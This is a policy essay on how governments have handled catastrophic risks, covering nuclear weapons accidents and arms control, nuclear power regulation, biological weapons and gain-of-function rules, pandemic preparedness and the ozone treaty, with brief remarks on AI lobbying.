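A donation to a candidate who is certain to win makes more sense as a way to gain a hearing afterwards than as a way to change the result. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. All the supporters were political donors, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three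 to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

Access does not necessarily change policy. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed nearly forty studies of whether campaign contributions affect how members of Congress vote. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. But votes are public, and much of the work on a bill happens before them. If a donor persuades a committee to drop a clause, or never to write it, the voting record will not show that influence.

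The threat of spending can also influence legislators without changing any election result. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.2 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, even if Bores would have lost without that spending. But Public First's support for Bores showed that a sponsor might also attract powerful allies. Nobody has yet measured which lesson legislators drew. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan, so it can still threaten to spend in the next one.

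Lobbyists also tend to do best on questions that few voters follow, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). This would explain why members of Congress with oil and gas donors followed those donors more closely when elections were distant. AI now attracts public attention, as the data-centre votes show, but many of the decisions that affect catastrophic risk still do not. A legislature may publicly promise strict safety tests and leave an agency to decide which dangers the tests must cover, what counts as a failure and who may see the results. On those points the agency will hear mostly from people paid to follow AI policy, and it will need the companies' help to find out what their models can do.

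## How have governments managed nuclear weapons and nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how governments handle a technology that could destroy civilisation. Lobbying explains little of that record, because states built the weapons for themselves. Nuclear power shows what happens when a government regulates a hazardous industry that it also wants to succeed, although a meltdown threatens a region rather than humanity.

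### How the arsenals grew and shrank

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*) and had fallen by 83 per cent to 12,187 by January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Russia holds 5,420 of these and the United States 5,042. The American numbers are the most reliable because the US government has published many of them. The table shows selected years from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), which leaves out retired warheads.

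| Year | American warheads |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 |
| 1967 (peak) | 31,255 |
| 1989 | 22,217 |
| 1991 | 19,008 |
| 1992 | 13,708 |
| 2010 | 5,066 |
| 2023 | 3,748 |

The drop of 5,300 between 1991 and 1992 followed President George H. W. Bush's decision to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit recent agreements for the worldwide decline, although most of it happened in the 1990s. Governments therefore made their deepest cuts when the rivalry behind the arsenals was ending, which is weaker evidence of good management than cuts during it would be. Some cuts did come during the rivalry, such as the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

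The number of usable warheads is rising again. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, and that the world total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. About 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, roughly enough to stop harvests for years in the climate model cited earlier.

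### The bombs that fell on Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses records from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, to explain what happened inside the bomb that came closer to exploding.

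A pin kept the bomb's generator from starting. The pin had to move sideways to come out, so a simple fall could not remove it, but the crew could pull it in wartime with a cord from the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, the strain pulled the pin. The bomb then behaved as if the crew had dropped it on a target. The generator supplied power, pressure switches responded to the changing altitude, the parachute opened and a timer ran. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch inside it sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because another switch, controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

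That switch was not very dependable. Sandia's engineers knew of about thirty other incidents in which switches of the same type had operated by accident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed". But the shock also broke the switch's contacts, and the bomb never charged the battery it needed to explode because its parachute had failed to open.

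A Sandia safety supervisor later wrote that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed. The failures at Goldsboro were related, because once the break-up had pulled the pin, the fall completed the later steps. The bomb therefore had little more protection than a single switch. If the four devices had failed independently, each in one crash in a hundred, all four would have failed together in one crash in 100 million.

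Less than three years before the crash, a briefing officer had told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". A 1959 Sandia study more candidly described safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because the air force wanted bombs that were ready for immediate use. The air force was already removing the cords from this type of bomb at the time of the crash, but it kept flying armed bombers around the clock for another seven years, until one crashed in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

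### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States watched for a Soviet attack with satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and radars that tracked the missiles. NORAD, the air defence headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts. It tested the lines to these posts by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles.

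At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip began replacing some of the zeros in the count of detected missiles with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that staff at every command post recognised the false alert within minutes. Some sensors reported directly to Strategic Air Command as well as to NORAD, and they showed no missiles. The missile counts also changed in ways that made no sense for a real attack, and different command posts saw different attacks. The separate sensors and the people comparing the data therefore worked as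 safeguards. The communications equipment failed, and NORAD could not catch the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traced three false warnings of attack in two weeks to the same component. After the second, engineers changed the software to recognise a repeat. But when NORAD ran the system again on 6 June to reproduce the fault, the software did not immediately recognise it, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report.

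Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, someone had accidentally put a test scenario into NORAD's live system, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Staff took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was false. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that the system was "fundamentally sound". He was right that the checks had worked, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system that September without acting effectively on earlier recommendations.

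Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Others have stressed luck. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm in November 1979, which made people more willing to doubt the warning. Calm relations can't be the whole explanation, because the staff also recognised the June 1980 error quickly, when the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse.

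### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few weapons and eliminated them in 1990. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory by 1996.

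The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation.

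The treaty cannot be credited with the whole gap between Kennedy's number and today's. Kennedy was warning of what would happen if prevention failed, and had reason to make the warning vivid. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty did not stop the most determined states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s that inspectors missed. Even so, about 180 states have given up a weapon that many of them could have built. Free riding was less of an obstacle than it is for most global public goods, because both superpowers gained a great deal from preventing other countries from getting the bomb.

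The part of the treaty that binds the nuclear powers has worked much less well. Members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran must never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

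### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. President Putin offered to keep to the limits while the two sides worked on a replacement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wants a wider agreement that includes China.

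That is a reasonable aim, but it has produced no negotiations. China has about 620 warheads and is building more, and refuses three-way cuts, arguing that the Russian and American arsenals are far larger. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither Russia nor the United States would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August.

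On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their countries, along with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022.

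Governments have also become more secretive. New START required the United States and Russia to share data about their nuclear forces, and both stopped publishing it in 2023. Britain and France no longer disclose the size of their arsenals. A government that can't see what its rival is building has more reason to assume the worst, so losing this information could be as harmful as losing the treaty's limits.

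### Is survival evidence of good management?

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence that governments have managed nuclear weapons carefully, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that careful management would have kept the yearly risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and careless management at 1 per cent. The chance of surviving the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test would then be about 93 per cent under careful management and 46 per cent under careless management. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should therefore put the odds at only about two to one in favour of careful management.

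People who look back on their own history will always find that humanity survived, whether their governments were skilful or lucky, because extinction would have left nobody to look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect an "anthropic shadow" and argue that it leads people to underestimate dangers that could wipe out humanity. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, denies that the effect biases estimates made from the historical record. Even if Thomas is right, survival supports careful management only by the two-to-one odds above. The absence of smaller nuclear wars is somewhat better evidence, because people would have survived those and remembered them.

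Officials have mistaken a lack of accidents for evidence of safety. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts reported that they could not say how likely some weapons were to explode in an accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that because no accidental explosion had happened, it was acceptable to do more studies and wait for better weapons.

Near-accidents are more informative, because witnesses survive to describe them and investigators can see how many safeguards were left. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when American officers conferred about a possible threat to North America. Only four led to a conference with more senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which would have involved the president. The warning system stopped nearly all its errors early, while the accident at Goldsboro got past every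 safeguard except the last switch. This is good evidence that the warning system was the better managed of the two, even though neither case ended in an explosion.

The number of nuclear states is informative for a similar reason. Humanity might well have survived with twenty of them, so our survival does not explain why there are only nine. Both kinds of evidence have gaps, however. The Sandia supervisor's account of Goldsboro became public only in 2013, and much less is known about Soviet accidents. A country that records its mistakes carefully may also look more dangerous than one that hides them.

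### The regulator that promoted reactors

Nuclear power avoids some of these problems, because the worst kind of accident has happened at several plants and investigators have found out why. In 1954 the US Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

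The two duties conflicted. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. Its experts repeated the estimate in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors companies were planning, and found that an accident could kill as many as 45,000. The commission did not release these results until 1973. By then, some of its scientists had publicly questioned whether the emergency cooling systems would work.

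Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The split removed the formal conflict between regulating the industry and promoting it, but after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old habit of promotion still influenced the new commission.

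### What the Fukushima inquiry found

Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up a commission of inquiry, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in 2012.

The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator neither told the public nor made TEPCO act. In 1993, officials considering whether plants should prepare for a long power failure had asked the operators to explain why this was unnecessary.

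These findings are much stronger evidence of regulatory capture than a list of donations or meetings. The commission documented that the industry tried to avoid new safety requirements, that the regulator was willing to go along, and which measures neither of them took. In 2012, Japan replaced the regulator with one that does not answer to the ministry promoting nuclear power. The danger was ordinary compared with an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. Engineers understood it, and fixing it would have cost far less than the accident did.

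### Can a regulator be too cautious?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that regulators have made a comparatively safe source of energy too expensive. Hannah Ritchie, in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020), estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those average rates, generating the same electricity from coal would kill nearly 200 more people a year, though a modern coal plant with good filters would kill far fewer.

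Fear of radiation can also do more harm than radiation itself. Japanese authorities attribute one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath. Germany closed eight reactors soon after the accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that the country's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

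It is harder to say how much regulators are to blame for the cost of reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied American plants and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of reactor containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation may also have caused some of the indirect expenses, since a company that new rules force to redesign a half-built plant must pay people while they wait. Poor management and falling productivity also raised costs.

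A regulator's incentives can therefore favour too much caution as well as too little. The public will blame it if a reactor it approved melts down, but nobody can identify the people who died of air pollution because it delayed another. Before Fukushima, Japan's regulator faced strong pressure from the industry and neglected a known danger. After Three Mile Island, American regulators had more to fear from another accident than from delay. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Both measures require the commission to take the consequences of delay more seriously, though neither makes it responsible for promoting the industry again.

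## How have governments managed dangerous biology and pandemics?

Governments find it harder to monitor each other's biological research than their missiles. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory and use much of the same equipment. Biology also poses two dangers with no close nuclear equivalent: natural pandemics and research that might accidentally start one.

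### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. Members may keep pathogens for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, in amounts that those purposes justify. Nearly 190 countries have joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. Negotiators spent more than six years drafting a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American defence laboratories and companies.

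The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. It helped to write the treaty and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation it founded in the early 1970s. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

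Rivalry explains the Soviet biological weapons program better than political short-termism, which cannot explain why Soviet leaders paid for two decades of research whose results they could not show to anyone. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it.

Secrecy makes this kind of distrust hard to reduce. Suppose a government puts the harm to itself from running a secret programme at 4 units, counting the money and the risk of exposure, and the harm from facing an armed rival without such weapons at 10. It will cheat if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 40 per cent, because the expected harm from complying is then more than 4. Two governments that would both prefer to comply may therefore both cheat. Inspections could lower each government's estimate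 of that chance and make its own cheating more likely to be exposed. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Four employees and a 2027 deadline

In *The Precipice*, Ord pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Its budget was about $1.4 million a year, or less than $8,000 per member country. The agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff.

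The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government that dislikes scrutiny, or wants something in return, can stop the others from building a stronger institution. Free riding is a poor explanation for the convention's small budget, because any large country could easily pay all of it.

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen it, including how compliance is checked. CBW Events (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in February to expand the role of the support staff but left the number of new posts blank. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the August session made progress on a body to review new science. Members remained divided over trade. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology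 for peaceful use, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons.

That left the group five days to negotiate before it had to report to a conference in 2027. When the final session opened on 7 December, UN secretary-general António Guterres said the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent scientific body (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

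CBW Events nonetheless sees an underlying success, because biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The ban probably helped by making these weapons disreputable, but many armed forces also doubted their military value. The Soviet case is also a reason for caution about how much anyone knows, because twenty years without proof of a Soviet programme would have looked like compliance.

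### From Asilomar to the first safety rules

Biologists began to regulate one kind of risky research before any accident forced them to. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this basis in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the experiments were safer than feared.

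Asilomar is good evidence that a profession and a government agency can act on a danger that is still hypothetical. The researchers sacrificed little, however, because the pause was short and they largely wrote the rules that ended it. They also left biological weapons off the agenda. Congress considered a law in 1977 and 1978 but dropped it after scientists lobbied against it, so the guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money.

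Those guidelines are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers many more hazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to follow the policy in all its biomedical research on these hazards, whoever paid for it. Companies without NIH funding would still be exempt.

### Who decides that an experiment is too dangerous?

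"Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The political dispute is about the small part of gain-of-function research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The dispute began in 2011 with two NIH-funded projects on bird flu. Supporters of such work say it helps scientists anticipate dangerous viruses and design vaccines. Critics say that scientists could learn as much from safer methods, and that a single accident could harm people worldwide. The table shows the main changes in American policy since then.

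| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Case-by-case review replaces the pause |
| May 2024 | The Biden administration issues a wider policy, to start on 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 120 days |
| 20 July 2026 | The replacement bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research |

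The 2017 review system was weak in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the health department was the only agency that set up a review process. The department did not publish its advisers' assessments or reveal how many projects, if any, sponsors withdrew after referral.

The health department, which includes NIH, was also judging research it paid for. This resembles the conflict inside the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where COVID-19 first appeared. Some critics argue that the 2014 pause should have covered that project, but NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later rules applied. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident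 or an infected animal. In 2024 the Republican majority on a congressional subcommittee judged an accident likely, while the Democrats said both explanations remained plausible. Either way, an agency that funded such research had a reason to read the rules narrowly.

Researchers may also have influenced the rules themselves. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the Biden administration's policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. This doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of evidence for capture. Scientists may have persuaded officials because they were right, since a broad definition of risky research can stop harmless and useful work.

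It is hard to say who was right, because no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents in the United States. Without such records, neither side can estimate how often a pathogen is likely to escape. A government could fill much of this gap by requiring every laboratory to report accidents.

### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy the day before it was due to start, after universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and later paused projects that might qualify. But the new policy took 441 days instead of 120. In September 2025, after the deadline, the magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky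 virus research.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is stricter than its predecessors. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work might count as dangerous. If it might, a single review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, examines it before any agency can fund it. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. But the review body only makes recommendations, and the funding agency still decides. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would instead let an independent board block funding.

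The policy's main weakness is its limited coverage. Under it, the government asks universities that receive federal money to report risky projects funded by others, but only encourages companies that receive none to adopt similar checks. A consulting firm estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. If the danger were spread evenly across this research, a rule that halved it outside the private sector would reduce the total by 37.5 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if some researchers moved to companies or countries outside the rules. A separate law covers private laboratories, but only if they handle pathogens or toxins on an official list.

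US rules on synthetic DNA also leave out some buyers. Some companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for sequences that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. From July 2027, NIH-funded scientists must buy only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the system to other buyers.

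Many microbiologists think the research policy goes too far. ASM, their main American professional society, says the policy's broad definitions would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, fears that the wording is too vague. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could make the policy anything "from too permissive to too restrictive". In mid-November 2026, days before agencies were due to publish detailed guidance, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still included the guidance as something for institutions to watch for.

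Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that American oversight had kept evolving as new threats emerged. Administrations of both parties have tightened the rules, which supports this account of its direction, but they used executive policies that a successor can replace. Congress has never passed a general law on laboratory safety. Confused administration explains more of this record than regulatory capture does. Short political horizons also contributed, because each new government could start again.

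### What the preparedness rankings missed

In October 2019, two months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a ranking of 195 countries by their ability to prevent and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. The World Health Organization later estimated that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 140 more deaths a year per 100,000 people than normal, and Britain about 109. Japan, which ranked 21st, and New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than normal.

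These four countries make the ranking look worse than it was. Australia came fourth and also did very well, and islands could close their borders more easily than most countries. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped produce the ranking, adjusted for countries' ages and for unreported deaths, and found that better-prepared countries generally had lower death rates. The United States was a striking exception.

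The ranking measured laboratories, plans and laws, but not whether leaders would use them well or citizens would cooperate. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in 2022 and found that standard measures of preparedness did not predict infection rates, but trust did. They calculated that the world might have had 40 per cent fewer infections if everyone had trusted their fellow citizens at least as much as Danes do. This estimate assumes that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot prove. Still, the American result is hard to blame on a lack of equipment or expertise.

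### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

Britain's failure is unusually well documented. In a statement titled *Module 1 Report*, Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, calls the belief that Britain was among the best-prepared countries "dangerously mistaken". The government had planned for influenza. It never properly tested its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, and abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected is one of the first defences against a new disease, but the government had no system for doing this that it could quickly expand.

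British officials had warning. In 2016 they held an exercise, called Alice, that simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the government did not change its main plan. Hallett blames a "labyrinthine" set of responsible bodies, poor risk assessment and groupthink among advisers.

This was mainly an institutional failure. Ministers had not ignored pandemics, which stood near the top of the national list of risks, and there is little sign that an industry steered them towards preparing for the wrong kind. Short-term political thinking may explain another part of the problem. Hospitals and social care were already running close to capacity, and voters rarely notice spending on spare beds. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal also took staff away from pandemic planning.

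According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Britain recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, and Hallett concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of them. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

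### A vaccine in eleven months

Governments did much better on vaccines. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

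The American government committed as much as $18 billion to its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed. It paid companies to build factories and produce doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. Some of the money was bound to be wasted, but delay would have been far more expensive. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, or about $100 billion a week if spread evenly over three years. Ending those losses a week sooner would have saved more than five times the amount committed to the programme.

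By then politicians had strong incentives to act, because voters were dying, results might arrive within months and companies stood to profit. The programme is therefore weak evidence of how governments treat a danger that nobody has yet experienced. The research behind it is better evidence, because public agencies had funded work on coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the technology used in the first vaccines, for many years without knowing when it would be useful. Governments can evidently make such long-term investments when an established research agency controls the money and no industry has to bear the cost.

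### Have governments learned?

Britain has acted on some of Hallett's advice. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the British government and the three devolved governments had replied to the first report by January 2025. That autumn they held a large national exercise called Pegasus. Hallett had recommended holding such an exercise at least every three years.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the Trump administration reportedly left it without staff in 2025. That August, the health department cancelled 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The country left the WHO in January 2026. Short-termism explains only part of this. A disaster can also make people less willing to fund the institutions that were supposed to prevent it, and many of the administration's supporters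 were angry about how officials had handled the pandemic. The administration itself distrusted both the WHO and the vaccines.

WHO member countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with none voting against it and 11 abstaining. The most contested part is a planned system for sharing pathogens. A country that reports a new disease early helps everyone else but may suffer for it. After South African scientists identified the Omicron variant in 2021, other governments banned flights from the country. Under the system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic.

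This is a sensible answer to free riding, because it rewards the country that provides the warning. But negotiators missed their target of finishing the details by May 2026, and WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that they were still negotiating in September. Countries must adopt this part before they can sign the agreement, which will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it. Even then, the WHO will have no power to make a government close its borders or share its vaccines.

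Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* that health officials and drug company executives asked governments in October to fund pandemic preparedness as national security instead of as optional health spending. Hallett similarly writes in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) that the state has as great a duty to prepare for a lethal disease as for a hostile force. Defence budgets survive changes of government better than most, partly because arms companies and their workers defend them. Drug companies could do the same for preparedness, but they would have much more reason to defend spending on drugs and vaccines than on contact tracing, which Britain lacked in 2020.

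## Where have governments acted early, and why did it work?

Governments have sometimes paid for protection before a danger did much harm. They have agreed to phase out gases that destroy ozone, searched for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and begun replacing encryption that future computers could break. None of these efforts is complete, but each has gone better than pandemic planning.

### The ozone treaty

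The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO 2025).

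The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the case against them was still largely theoretical. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs were the cause, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required an almost complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

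The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had fought regulation and largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s. But in September 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988, less than two weeks after a scientific panel published stronger evidence, it announced it would stop making CFCs.

The first of these changes came before the decisive measurements, so science alone doesn't explain it. The rule DuPont supported benefited the public, but it also suited the company's business. DuPont expected new American rules and did not want foreign rivals to keep selling CFCs after it had to stop. It could also charge more for substitutes, but only if a rule made customers give up cheaper CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, so it was not risking much.

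Free riding was a smaller obstacle than usual. According to official American estimates tabulated by the economist Scott Barrett, acting alone would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. With the treaty, the benefits rose to $3,575 billion. The United States would therefore have gained by acting alone even if the $1,373 billion estimate was fifty times too high.

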